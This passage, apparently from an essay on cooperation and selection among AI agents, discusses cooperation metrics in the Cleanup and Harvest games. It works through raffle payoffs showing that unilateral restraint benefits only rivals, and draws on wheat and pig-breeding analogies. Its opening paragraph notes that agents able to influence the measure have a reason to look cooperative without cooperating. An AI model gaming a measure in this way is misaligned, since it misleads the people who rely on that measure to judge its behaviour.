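Cooperation is difficult to measure. In Cleanup, the program counted how often an agent had cleaned in the previous game. In Harvest, it treated agents that scored below their group's average as more cooperative, but an agent could also score badly because it was clumsy. Wang and colleagues note that such games don't normally provide honest signals of cooperativeness. If agents can influence the measure, they have a reason to look cooperative without cooperating.

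### When one developer holds back alone

One developer can change the rules for every agent in a training run, but in a market, a developer that limits its own agents may only help its rivals. If one player in the raffle never spends more than 10, an unrestricted opponent does best by spending about 21.6.

| | Restrained player nets | Other player nets | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither holds back | 25 | 25 | 50 |
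| One holds back | 21.6 | 46.8 | 31.6 |
| Both hold back | 40 | 40 | 20 |

One player's restraint reduces the total waste, but only the other player benefits. The restrained player nets 3.4 less than if neither had held back. Selection by rank would also eliminate the restrained player.

Modern wheat did badly next to a traditional variety in the mixture described earlier, and Sadras reports a similar result from Australia. Halberd, an old variety, yielded about 17% more next to the modern variety Scepter than next to other Halberd plants, while Scepter's yield fell by a similar percentage. The modern variety's advantage therefore depends on farmers sowing whole fields of it.

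According to Muir's interview with Prosocial World, one pig breeding company used group selection successfully, and its animals' welfare improved rapidly. After a sale, the new owners got rid of these lines, calling the pigs "a bunch of pacifists" that lost fights when mixed with other pigs. Farms often mix breeds, so the owners preferred aggressive animals. A company whose AI agents must bargain with other companies' agents could have the same reason to abandon restraint, unless a rule requires restraint from all of them or its agents can recognise and avoid aggressive partners.
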